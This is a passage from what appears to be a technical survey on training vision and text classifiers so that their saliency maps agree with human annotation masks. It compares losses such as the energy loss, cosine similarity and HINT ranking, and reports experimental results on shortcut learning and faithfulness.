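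All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on the network. For any given u, h changes smoothly with a and b unless it has reached 0 or 1, so ordinary gradients work. The chance of an exact 0 also has a simple formula:

P(h = 0) = 1 − (1 − x^a)^b, where x = −l / (r − l)

The expected number of selected words is the sum of 1 − P(h = 0) over all the words. This sum is also smooth, so training can steer it towards a target such as 13% of the text.

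Bastings and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, using human annotations only for evaluation. The table gives the share of selected words that annotators had also marked as relevant to the beer's look, smell or palate:

| Method | Look (13% selected) | Smell (7%) | Palate (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Random 0 or 1, with REINFORCE | 94.8% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
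| HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

Learning a selection worked much better than thresholding attention, even though each method selected about the same amount of text. The scores don't measure how many of the marked words each method missed. On film reviews with five classes, HardKuma reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text. A model that used the full text reached 47.4%, and the REINFORCE version reached 42.2%.

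At test time, HardKuma assigns each word 0, 1 or an intermediate value, whichever of the three is most likely. The evaluation makes this output binary by counting every word above 0 as selected.

### Exact zeros from sparse attention

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, object that random masks complicate training and require careful tuning. Sparse attention avoids the randomness. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which gives every word at least a little weight. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, propose a replacement that can give exact zeros:

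sparsemax weight of word i = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

Here zᵢ is the word's score, and τ is the one threshold at which the weights add up to 1. To find it, they sort the scores and take the largest k for which 1 + k × (kth highest score) exceeds the sum of the k highest scores. Then:

τ = (sum of the k highest scores − 1) / k

Take the phrase "the romance was enchanting", with made-up scores:

| | the | romance | was | enchanting |
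|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Softmax | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Sparsemax | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

For k = 2, 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 exceeds 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. For k = 3, 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 doesn't exceed 2.3. So k is 2, and τ = (2.0 − 1)/2 = 0.5. *The Explanation Game* (2020) takes the words with non-zero weights as the explanation, so nobody has to choose how many to keep.

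The number of selected words still depends on the scale of the scores. Halving all four scores gives weights of 0, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, so "was" is also selected. Guerreiro and Martins note that ordinary sparse attention offers no direct way to control how many words are selected. Their method adds this control while still avoiding random sampling.

Gradients pass only through the selected words. Raising the score of "enchanting" by 0.1 raises its weight by 0.05 and lowers that of "romance" by 0.05, but a small change to the score of "was" changes no weights. If an annotator marked "was", a squared-difference explanation loss would give its score no gradient. Martins and Astudillo derived a matching loss that solves this problem, because its gradient for each word is the sparsemax weight minus the target. With a target of 0.25 for each of the four words, the gradient for "was" is −0.25, so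 training raises its score.

In one experiment on predicting whether one sentence follows from another, sparsemax attention performed about as well as softmax attention. Sparsemax attention may still be an unfaithful explanation of the model's prediction, so a weight of 0 on a word doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

### ALIGN: learning masks without annotators

In ALIGN, Hong and colleagues replace human masks with masks from a second network, the mask generator, which learns what to select but outputs graded values, not binary ones.

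The mask generator is a small convolutional network. It multiplies the image by its mask to get the visible part, and by 1 minus the mask to get the hidden part. The classifier then computes the probability of the correct class for each part:

mask loss = (1 − (probability from visible part − probability from hidden part))² + 10 × mask size + roughness

If the visible part gives a probability of 0.9 and the hidden part 0.2, the first term is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The size term keeps the generator from selecting the whole image, and the roughness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

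The classifier's loss adds two terms to the task loss. The first is the binary cross-entropy between the classifier's Grad-CAM map and the generated mask. The second penalizes differences between the saliency map of two blended images of the same class and the blend of their separate maps. Both terms have a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the dataset.

Training starts with 200 steps for the classifier alone, because a mask based on an untrained classifier would be meaningless. Training then alternates between the two networks for another 100 steps, keeping one fixed while updating the other.

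Hong and colleagues tested what the masks contribute on VLCS, which combines four photo collections with the same five classes. They compared ALIGN with versions that used no masks, outlines from the general-purpose segmentation model SAM, or simply the brightness of each pixel. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Collection | Ordinary training | No masks | SAM outlines | Brightness | ALIGN |
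|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.35 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.80 | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.73 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 80.87 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |

SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four collections and brightness masks lowered it on three, although they conclude that even these masks are better than none. ALIGN's learned masks did better than SAM's on all four. Compared with no masks, they raised accuracy by about a point on two collections and made almost no difference on the others. On VOC2007, brightness masks did just as well as ALIGN's, although brightness has nothing to do with relevance.

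On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations, ALIGN was 2 to 6 points more accurate than ordinary training at three locations and 4 points less accurate at the fourth. Its saliency maps also looked more faithful. In each of two tests, one that keeps only the salient pixels and one that removes them, ALIGN beat ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets.

Hong and colleagues tested their theory that ignoring the background helps in new surroundings by training on one collection or location and testing on the others. On VLCS, ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of 12 combinations, averaging 65.9% compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. Individual results ranged from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6. On Terra Incognita, ALIGN was best in only 1 of 12 combinations. It averaged 31.8%, slightly above the 31.1% for ordinary training but below the other three saliency-based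 methods tested, which averaged 32.7% to 34.5%. Terra Incognita's cameras are at fixed locations, which makes it a natural test of reliance on the background, so these results are weak support for the theory.

### The order inside the selected region

A binary explanation gives every selected pixel a 1, which discards the order of importance inside the selected region. In Map A, pixel 4 has 2.5 times the saliency of pixel 5, but both become 1. The three selected pixels can be ranked in six ways, as can the other three, so 36 rankings produce the same binary map.

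This can be an advantage in training because, as with the threshold comparison in RES, the loss doesn't push saliency to be uniform. But if the annotator outlined a whole husky, a loss that depends only on which pixels are selected can't correct a network that relies on the dog's back instead of its eyes.

The order is useful to people who read the explanations. A radiologist with limited time would want to know which part of a highlighted lung to check first. A project can keep the order by using the binary version only in the loss and showing people the graded map.

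## Losses that do not require saliency to equal the mask

Binary selection removes the pressure towards equal saliency inside the mask, but it needs a cut-off and a way to pass gradients through a hard step. Other losses avoid both problems by keeping the saliency map continuous and using the mask only to define where saliency should lie or which pixels should have more of it than others.

### Penalising saliency outside the mask

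The oldest of these losses is the penalty that Ross and colleagues used against the grey squares in their MNIST experiment:

outside penalty = sum over irrelevant pixels of (∂(sum of log probabilities of all classes) / ∂(pixel))²

They used log probabilities because these worked best in practice. Rao and colleagues extend the penalty to other explanation methods by replacing the gradient with a saliency map divided by its largest absolute value:

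general outside penalty = sum over unmarked pixels of saliency²

Map A has saliencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 outside the mask, so its penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. Map B has no saliency there, so its penalty is 0.

The penalty's formula leaves out the marked pixels, so it does not push their saliency toward a uniform value. But they can still affect the penalty, because saliency is divided by its maximum. If the raw saliency of pixel 4 in Map A doubles and nothing else changes, the normalized values outside the mask halve and the penalty falls to 0.035, although the model is as sensitive to the background as before. Without the division, though, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking all its gradients.

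Squaring also makes the penalty small for faint saliency spread over many pixels. Nine background pixels with a saliency of 0.1 add as much to the penalty as one pixel with 0.3, despite having three times as much saliency in total. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for models that answer questions about images, instead scales each map to a length of 1 and adds up absolute values.

Ross and colleagues showed on artificial images that the penalty can change which rule a network learns. Each image had 5 × 5 pixels, and two rules separated the classes equally well: the four corners had the same colour, or the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. A network trained without the penalty always learned the corner rule, but applying the penalty to the corners made it learn the other one. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 50 if every training batch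 included some of them.

When the penalty covered everything except the corners, the network also needed less training data, reaching 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, while ordinary training needed almost 10,000. Penalising the corners instead reduced accuracy when there were few images, probably because the remaining rule was harder to learn. An outside penalty can therefore reduce accuracy even when the annotation is correct.

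### Maximising the energy score

Rao and colleagues turn the energy score, the share of positive saliency inside the mask, into a loss by reversing its sign:

energy loss = −(energy score)

Map A gets −0.77 and Map B gets −1, the best possible value. Multiplying a map by a constant does not change its loss, so the map needs no normalisation.

To see what the loss does during training, write I for the saliency inside the mask and T for the total. A small increase in a pixel's saliency changes the energy score at these rates:

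marked pixel: (T − I) / T²

unmarked pixel: −I / T²

Map A has I = 2.0 and T = 2.6, so the rates are 0.09 for each marked pixel and −0.30 for each unmarked one. Training therefore pushes each background pixel down about three times as hard as it pushes each flower pixel up. It pushes all three marked pixels up equally, whatever their current saliency, and moving saliency from one marked pixel to another leaves the loss unchanged. The energy loss therefore favours neither uniform saliency inside the mask nor a single peak, and the task loss determines how the saliency is distributed there.

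Map B's perfect score is desirable when the mask is larger than the evidence. If an annotator outlines a whole husky, a network that relies on the eyes already satisfies the energy loss. A map that covers only the diseased part of a box around a lesion also satisfies it.

It is a defect when the whole region matters, as it does when judging the size of a tumour. Relying on a single spot can also be fragile, because a leaf across pixel 4 would hide all the evidence behind Map B. Neither the energy loss nor the outside penalty discourages the network from using a shortcut inside the mask, such as a ruler next to a mole in a loosely drawn box.

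### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats the mask and the map as two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (sum of mask × saliency) / (√(sum of mask²) × √(sum of saliency²))

Ying and colleagues chose cosine similarity because human and model scores don't share a scale. Their printed formula adds the similarity to the training loss. Minimising that loss would make the map less similar to the annotation, so their software presumably reverses the sign. The usual loss is 1 minus the similarity. For Map A, the similarity is 2.0 / (1.73 × 1.29) = 0.90 and the loss is 0.10. For Map B, the similarity is 1 / (1.73 × 1) = 0.58 and the loss is 0.42.

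The preference for Map A comes partly from uniformity pressure. For a binary mask and a map without negative values, the formula can be rearranged:

cosine similarity = energy score × √(effective number of salient pixels / number of marked pixels)

The effective number is (sum of saliency)² / (sum of saliency²). It equals 1 if one pixel has all the saliency and 10 if ten pixels share it equally. Map A has an effective number of 4.1, so its similarity is 0.77 × √(4.1/3) = 0.90. Map B has a perfect energy score but an effective number of 1, so its similarity is only √(1/3) = 0.58.

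With a mask of 10,000 pixels, a map like B would have a similarity of 0.01. The similarity reaches 1 only if every marked pixel has the same saliency and every other pixel has none. Even if Map A lost all its background saliency, its loss would only fall from 0.10 to 0.06, because the flower's three pixels would still differ.

Unlike the absolute difference, cosine similarity therefore ignores the scale of the saliency values, but it still requires their relative values to match the target's. It suits graded targets, such as the scores in Ying and colleagues' human annotations, better than binary masks, because a perfect score then requires saliency to be graded in the same way as the target.

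VisFIS combines the cosine loss and the outside penalty with the task loss and two terms that train on altered images. It raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points on test questions whose answers follow a different distribution from the training data. Random annotations gave no such improvement, so the gain depended on the human annotations. These results don't show how much the cosine loss contributes on its own. Dembinsky and colleagues tested the terms separately and found that the two explanation losses improved plausibility more than robustness.

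### Ranking losses

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, compare only the order of the scores. Human importance in their data lies between 0 and 1 while a network's gradients have no upper limit, so the values themselves aren't comparable. Their method, HINT, also trains models to answer questions about images. It divides each image into regions that may contain objects and gives each region a human score:

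human importance of a region = (average annotation inside it) / (average inside it + average outside it)

This can turn a binary mask into graded scores. If we split the wildflower row into three regions of two pixels each, pixels 1 and 2 get 0, pixels 3 and 4 get 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and pixels 5 and 6 get 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The scores differ because some regions fit the mask better than others, not because anyone judged them more important.

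The network's score for a region is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. HINT then finds every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people:

HINT loss = sum over misranked pairs of |difference between the network's two scores| + λ × task loss

Here λ multiplies the task loss, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it to 10 for question answering.

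The ranking part also works on single pixels. Map A has no misranked pairs, so its loss is 0. If pixel 6 had a saliency of 0.45 instead of 0.30, it would outrank pixel 5, which has 0.40, and the loss would be 0.05. Training would then lower pixel 6's saliency and raise pixel 5's until the two were equal.

It would then stop, because a tie costs nothing. Map B therefore also gets 0, and so does a map with equal saliency everywhere. A margin is a common way to fix this:

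margin loss = sum over pairs of max(0, margin − (saliency of marked pixel − saliency of unmarked pixel))

The table compares the losses on four maps, each divided by its largest value. The second map is Map A after the saliency of pixel 4 fell from 1.0 to 0.6.

| Loss | Map A | Map A with a lower peak | Map B | Equal saliency everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside penalty | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0 | 3 |
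| 1 − energy score | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| HINT, ranking part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin loss, margin 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Lowering the peak reduces the cosine loss, even though it makes the model rely relatively more on the background. It also reduces the margin loss, because dividing by a smaller maximum widens the gap between pixels 5 and 6. The margin loss stops affecting a pair once the gap is large enough, so it pushes toward uniform saliency less strongly than the cosine loss does.

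Ranking every pixel takes a lot of computation. If a mask covers a tenth of a 224 × 224 pixel image, there are about 227 million pairs of marked and unmarked pixels. Ranking fifty regions instead involves only 1,225 pairs.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a set of questions about photographs in which the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport ..." might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. They had human attention maps for about 6% of the data. People had made these maps by sharpening parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. The figures are accuracy in percent:

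| Method | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 |
| Ranking loss on attention weights | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 |
| HINT, ranking loss on gradients | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 |

The choice of explanation method mattered more here than the choice of loss, since the same ranking loss failed when applied to attention. The paper argues that later layers can ignore what the model attends to, whereas a gradient depends on the whole network. The gradient scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with a test that hides regions and measures the change in the answer's score, compared with 0.10 for attention.

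HINT's maps still didn't closely resemble the human ones. Their rank correlation with human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The human maps may not have caused the gain in accuracy. Ying and colleagues cite later research in which similar methods improved question answering just as much with random annotations. Most of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, which is consistent with training having generally weakened the model's habitual answers.

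### A controlled comparison of four losses

Papers that propose a loss usually test it on their own data with one network and one explanation method. Rao and colleagues compared four losses under the same conditions: the energy loss, the outside penalty, the absolute difference, and the version of cross-entropy that acts only inside the mask. They used boxes as masks on two standard photo collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, in which a picture can contain several classes of object.

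They fine-tuned three kinds of ResNet-50:

- an ordinary network, explained by the gradient times the input or by Grad-CAM
- an X-DNN, a variant for which Integrated Gradients takes only one backward pass
- a B-cos network, whose design provides each pixel's contribution to the score directly

Each loss was applied to saliency at either the input or the last convolutional layer, and some tests were repeated at layers in between. To save time, each training step used the saliency map of only one randomly chosen class per image.

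A higher weight on the explanation loss often improves the maps but worsens the predictions, so choosing a single best model would have been arbitrary. Rao and colleagues trained each combination with three values of this weight and scored every saved version on F1 for classification, the energy score and IoU. They dropped a version if another scored at least as high on all three measures and higher on at least one. The remaining versions form the Pareto front. For example, if only F1 and the energy score counted and three models scored 80 and 60, 78 and 70, and 77 and 65, the first two would stay because the first has the highest F1 and the second has the highest energy score. The third would be dropped because the second beats it on both. If one loss's front lies above another's everywhere, that loss is better however a user weighs the measures.

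The energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and the energy score across all three networks, both layers and both datasets. The absolute-difference loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and IoU, with few exceptions. Cross-entropy inside the mask barely changed the saliency maps.

In each comparison, the winning loss was thus the one closest to the evaluation measure. These results are useful to someone who already knows which measure they want, but they can't show which loss is better in general.

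Rao and colleagues ran a more independent test on the VOC test images that had exact object outlines, measuring how much of the saliency inside each box lay on the object. The energy loss did better than the absolute difference for every network and layer, although neither loss used outlines in training. This supports the idea that a loss that doesn't constrain how saliency is distributed inside the box helps the model ignore the background there.

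Results varied as much between networks as between losses. With the energy loss at the input layer on VOC, the B-cos network reached an energy score of 71.7% and an F1 of 79.4%. The best energy scores were 62.3% for the X-DNN and 55.8% for the ordinary network, both with an F1 of about 69%. Input-level maps of these two networks are noisy, which may make them hard to train. At the last layer, all three networks improved consistently.

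Improving the maps usually lowered F1 somewhat, which makes sense when the test photographs contain the same helpful context as the training ones. But one X-DNN gained 7.2 points in energy score and 1.4 in F1, and another gained 11.9 points in IoU and 1.4 in F1.

### Fewer and rougher boxes

Rao and colleagues also tested how much annotation the losses need. With boxes for only 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the energy score of a B-cos network rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, with a drop of 2.5 in F1. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. They raised the weight of the explanation loss when there were fewer boxes, so the effect might be smaller with the usual weight.

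Enlarging the training boxes harmed models trained with the absolute difference, but enlargements of 10%, 25% or 50% barely affected models trained with the energy loss, as measured against the original boxes. With a larger box, the energy loss merely stops reducing saliency in most of the added background.

Rao and colleagues describe the energy loss as highly robust to annotation errors, but their tests cover only boxes that are too large. If the annotation were too small and missed pixel 3 of the wildflower, Map A's energy score would fall from 0.77 to 0.54, and training would push down the saliency of pixel 3 as hard as that of the background. The same happens to an object that nobody marked. RES can avoid this by leaving uncertain regions unlabelled, and the energy loss and the outside penalty could do the same by ignoring those pixels.

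### Birds on the wrong background

Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, in which every training photograph shows a bird on its usual background, tests predictions instead of maps. The figures are accuracy in percent on the two combinations absent from training and on the whole test set:

| Network and layer | Explanation loss | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
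| B-cos, input | none | 43.4 | 37.2 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, input | energy | 56.1 | 40.4 | 71.2 |
| B-cos, input | absolute difference | 51.1 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary, last layer | none | 53.7 | 39.6 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary, last layer | energy | 60.7 | 56.1 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary, last layer | absolute difference | 55.4 | 57.1 | 77.8 |
| Ordinary, input | energy | 47.9 | 42.4 | 71.2 |

The paper's main results are the B-cos figures for waterbirds on land, which it calls the worst group. The energy loss raised accuracy there from 43.4% to 56.1%, and the absolute difference raised it to 51.1%. But accuracy was lowest for landbirds on water, where the energy loss raised it by only about 3 points and the absolute difference did not improve it. The B-cos network must still have relied heavily on the background.

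The ordinary network improved much more at its last layer, where the two losses were almost equal overall. At the input, the energy loss made this network worse at recognising waterbirds on land. The energy loss therefore has a modest advantage in this experiment, but the choice of network and layer can matter more.

Rao and colleagues also reversed the task. The network had to classify the background, and the mask covered everything outside the box. The energy loss raised the B-cos network's overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%, and the absolute-difference loss raised it to 82.2%. For the ordinary network, three of the four combinations of loss and layer did worse than training without an explanation loss.

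### Tests on transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Rao and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a small B-cos vision transformer and found the same pattern, with the energy loss best on the energy score and the absolute difference best on IoU.

*Learning from the Right Regions* tests an energy-type loss on larger transformers. It trains one model to detect 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays, and compares each abnormality's Grad-CAM map only with the boxes for that abnormality. After min–max rescaling, it keeps saliency values of at least 0.5 and penalises the share of them outside the boxes. This version therefore does not penalise weak saliency in the background. Map A, for example, would have a loss of 0 because only pixels 3 and 4 pass the cut-off.

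The energy scores rose sharply all the same. The weight is the one on the explanation loss, and F1 covers all 14 abnormalities together:

| Network | Energy score, no guidance | Energy score, weight 0.1 | Energy score, weight 1 | F1, no guidance | F1, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
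| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Most of the improvement appears at the lowest weight, so a project could start there. The method helped least when a box was much smaller than a Grad-CAM cell. The F1 differences come from single training runs, so the smaller ones may be due to chance. The study measures the same kind of map it trains, and it states that the higher scores don't establish that the maps are faithful.

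Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, provide evidence about which half of an explanation loss matters more. They fine-tuned vision transformers on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with machine-made masks of telling parts, such as a bird's beak and wings. Their loss has one term that raises saliency inside the mask and another that lowers it outside, and they removed each in turn. The figures are accuracy in percent for the transformer ViT-B:

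| Version | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A (photographs that fool models) | Rotated objects | ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.53 | 16.09 | 39.18 | 33.81 |
| Both terms | 82.57 | 24.11 | 46.25 | 36.34 |
| Inside term only | 82.50 | 19.14 | 42.31 | 35.13 |
| Outside term only | 81.26 | 24.10 | 45.61 | 34.37 |

On ImageNet-A and the rotated objects, lowering saliency outside the mask achieved nearly all of the improvement by itself. This supports the outside term, since misleading backgrounds are most likely to matter on these tests. On art and cartoons, which often have plain backgrounds, the inside term contributed more. The comparison is slightly uneven because the outside term had a weight of 1.2 and the inside term only 0.5. The paper's figures for the full method on ImageNet-A also range from 24.1% to 27.8% between tables, so only the larger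 differences are convincing.

Elisha and colleagues needed another term to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones. They report that without it, the maps closely resemble the object outlines but accuracy drops severely.

*Visual Grounding with Attention-Driven Constraint Balancing* (2024) applies a similar idea to models that find the object a sentence describes. Attention weights add up to 1, so the attention inside the box is already an energy score, and the paper trains it towards 1 with cross-entropy. In its simplest form, the loss is:

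attention loss = −log(attention inside the box)

The logarithm makes the gradient much larger than that of Rao and colleagues' energy loss when the model starts with little of its attention inside the box. If only 5% is inside, the gradient is 20 times as large.

The paper warns that this constraint isn't always reliable, because a sentence may mention background objects. To find "the man next to the bicycle", a model has to use the bicycle, which lies outside the box around the man. The paper therefore adjusts the strength of the constraint for each layer. The same problem affects every loss that treats the area outside a mask as irrelevant, so a box around the answer is a suitable mask only if it contains the evidence for that answer.

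## Whether better agreement changes what the model relies on

An explanation loss acts only on the saliency map, even if the mask contains exactly the right evidence. Training can lower the loss by changing the map while the network keeps using a watermark or a background. The energy score and IoU can't detect this because they measure the map. Higher accuracy on ordinary test photographs, which RES achieved, doesn't rule this out either, because any shortcut in the training data usually works on those photographs too.

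### How a map can move on its own

One loophole is that adding the same amount to every class score leaves a classifier's predictions unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can itself depend on the image. Take a classifier with two classes and only two input features, a flower and a watermark:

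score for "wildflower" = flower + 3 × watermark

score for "other" = 0

The gradient map for "wildflower" gives the flower 1 and the watermark 3, so its energy score is 0.25 if the mask covers the flower. Now add 4 × flower − 3 × watermark to both scores:

score for "wildflower" = 5 × flower

score for "other" = 4 × flower − 3 × watermark

The difference between the scores is still flower + 3 × watermark, so every prediction stays the same. But the map for "wildflower" now has a perfect energy score. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses the same trick to radically alter a network's Grad-CAM heatmaps without changing its output probabilities.

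The change does not affect maps computed from the probabilities. It also leaves the difference between the two classes' maps the same, at 1 for the flower and 3 for the watermark. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) tested this difference on networks that they had deliberately trained to highlight the edges of the image. Most of these networks learned to produce the misleading maps, although the iris network did so only partly. In their examples, subtracting the wrong class's map from the right class's map restored more plausible regions, such as the area around the eyes in a face.

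Gradients have another weakness, because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a watermark is either absent (w = 0) or fully present (w = 1) in every training image, and adds this amount to the class score:

watermark's contribution = 3w² − 2w³

The contribution is 0 without the watermark and 1 with it. Its slope is 6w − 6w², which is 0 in both cases, so a gradient penalty would be 0 on every training image even though the network uses the watermark. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show this problem in a small network whose decision boundary ignored the irrelevant feature close to each training point but curved in between. They also prove, for a simpler type of model, that zero gradients at the training points make the model ignore a feature elsewhere only if the whole function is very smooth. Forcing a network to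 be that smooth can make it worse at using the relevant features.

### Testing what the model uses

The most direct test breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. Ross and colleagues did this by randomizing the shade of their grey squares in the test images. If accuracy drops, the network was using the shortcut.

Another test shows the network the object and the shortcut separately:

object preference = accuracy on object-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

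Both accuracies matter, as well as the difference between them. If training lowers object-only accuracy from 70% to 50% and shortcut-only accuracy from 90% to 60%, the preference for the object (the first accuracy minus the second) rises from −20 to −10 points, even though the network has become worse at recognising the object.

To measure the map's faithfulness, Ying and colleagues alter the input in two common ways:

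comprehensiveness = confidence on the full input − confidence without the highlighted part

sufficiency = confidence on the full input − confidence on the highlighted part alone

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but it can score well on both even when the model uses the wrong evidence. For example, if a network relies on a watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark.

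These tests also create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats them as valid only if the model was also trained on inputs with parts hidden. Srinivas and Fleuret say the tests should measure changes in probability or accuracy, because changes in the raw score can be manipulated in the same way as the maps.

### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

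Dembinsky and colleagues applied all of these tests to the same networks. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs, used each garment's exact outline as its mask, and trained networks to recognise ten types of garment. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but in only 10% of the main test set, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

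They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with four additional losses taken from VisFIS. Two of them change the training images:

- **Object only.** The network must also classify a copy of the image in which an average colour replaces everything outside the garment.
- **Object removed.** The network must be equally unsure about all ten classes when a circle covers the garment. A hole in the shape of the garment would give the answer away.

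The other two act on the gradient map. The first penalises the share of saliency outside the mask, which is 1 minus the energy score if the map sums to 1. The second is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the mask.

The losses on the map raised the energy score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on edited images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The object-only version gave the clearest gains, mainly against coloured squares and strongly linked backgrounds. None of the methods helped noticeably when the training images had no shortcut, so the object-only gains probably came from weakening shortcuts rather than from having more training images. The transformer results followed the same pattern, with less room for improvement.

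The reported accuracy gains are probably too high, however. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights for each loss, chose the one with the best test accuracy, and measured the gain on the same test set. If no weight had any effect and the results varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five would still beat the baseline by about 1.2 points on average. This could explain much of the 1.6-point gain but less of the 4.8-point one. In practice, developers also couldn't choose the weight this way unless they already had images without the shortcut.

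Object-only training also shifted the network's preference towards the garment most reliably. However, the object-only test images have the same plain background as the edited training images, so this evidence is not fully independent of the training. The accuracy test with random shortcuts doesn't have this problem.

The maps appear to have changed more than the networks did. Training on gradient maps also improved two related kinds of map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but maps that measure the effect of hiding parts of the image, such as LIME, improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. If the network had simply switched from relying on the square to relying on the garment, all of these maps should have shown the switch.

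To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced 5% of the pixels at a time, once starting with the most salient and once with the least salient. For LIME and a similar method, they replaced whole image segments. After each step they recorded a 1 if the network still predicted the same class and a 0 if it didn't:

faithfulness score = sum over steps of (result when removing the least salient first − result when removing the most salient first) × weight

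Step i out of n has weight ((n − i + 1)/n)³, so with 20 steps, the first has weight 1 and the tenth has weight of about 0.17.

The faithfulness score did not track accuracy or plausibility. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, object-only training improved accuracy and object preference, but the score fell for all six kinds of map. With coloured squares that matched 95% of the time, combining all four losses improved accuracy, object preference and the energy score, but the faithfulness score fell again. The original maps had been faithful because they highlighted the square. The new maps highlighted the garment, although the network probably still relied partly on the square. The conclusions were similar when noise replaced the average colour, so the choice of colour doesn't explain the drop.

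Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. Agreement with a mask may be a reasonable sign that a network trained on labels alone relies on sensible evidence, but it is a much weaker sign when the network was trained to produce that agreement.

### Using the mask to edit the image

Object-only training avoids the mismatch between graded saliency and binary masks, because it never compares the two:

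edited image = mask × image + (1 − mask) × average colour

A binary mask can be used directly to edit an image, because a 1 means "keep this pixel" and a 0 means "replace it". There is no saliency map to normalise or threshold, and nothing pushes the saliency to be uniform. In the wildflower row, the edited image keeps pixels 3, 4 and 5, and the network can rely on pixel 4 alone or on all three.

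Small annotation errors also do less harm. If the outline cuts off a petal tip at pixel 6, the edited copy loses that evidence, but the original image stays in the training set. An explanation loss would instead push down the petal tip's saliency.

Hiding the unimportant regions of an image requires binary annotations, so graded ones need a cut-off. Ying and colleagues, who had graded human scores for the regions of each image, used cut-offs of 0.85, 0.55 and 0.3 for their three datasets.

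Editing works only if the mask separates the shortcut from the object. If every photograph of a shirt has a red tint, the tint also covers the shirt, so the edited copy keeps it. Object-only training accordingly gave weaker and less consistent gains against colour casts. Losses on the saliency map compared better with it there, but their gains were also small and inconsistent. A saliency map shows which regions the network uses, so high saliency on the shirt could mean that the network uses the shape or the tint. Randomly changing the colours during training would target this shortcut more directly and would not need a mask.

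Editing, like losses on the saliency map, fails when a shortcut lies inside the mask or when the mask leaves out context the task needs.

Instead of replacing the irrelevant pixels, Heo and colleagues perturb them during training and require the right answer anyway. Random noise is the simplest version, but it can fail when there are many irrelevant pixels. They show this with a linear model that has one relevant feature and D irrelevant ones, each of which reveals the answer exactly:

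weight of the relevant feature = K / (K + D)

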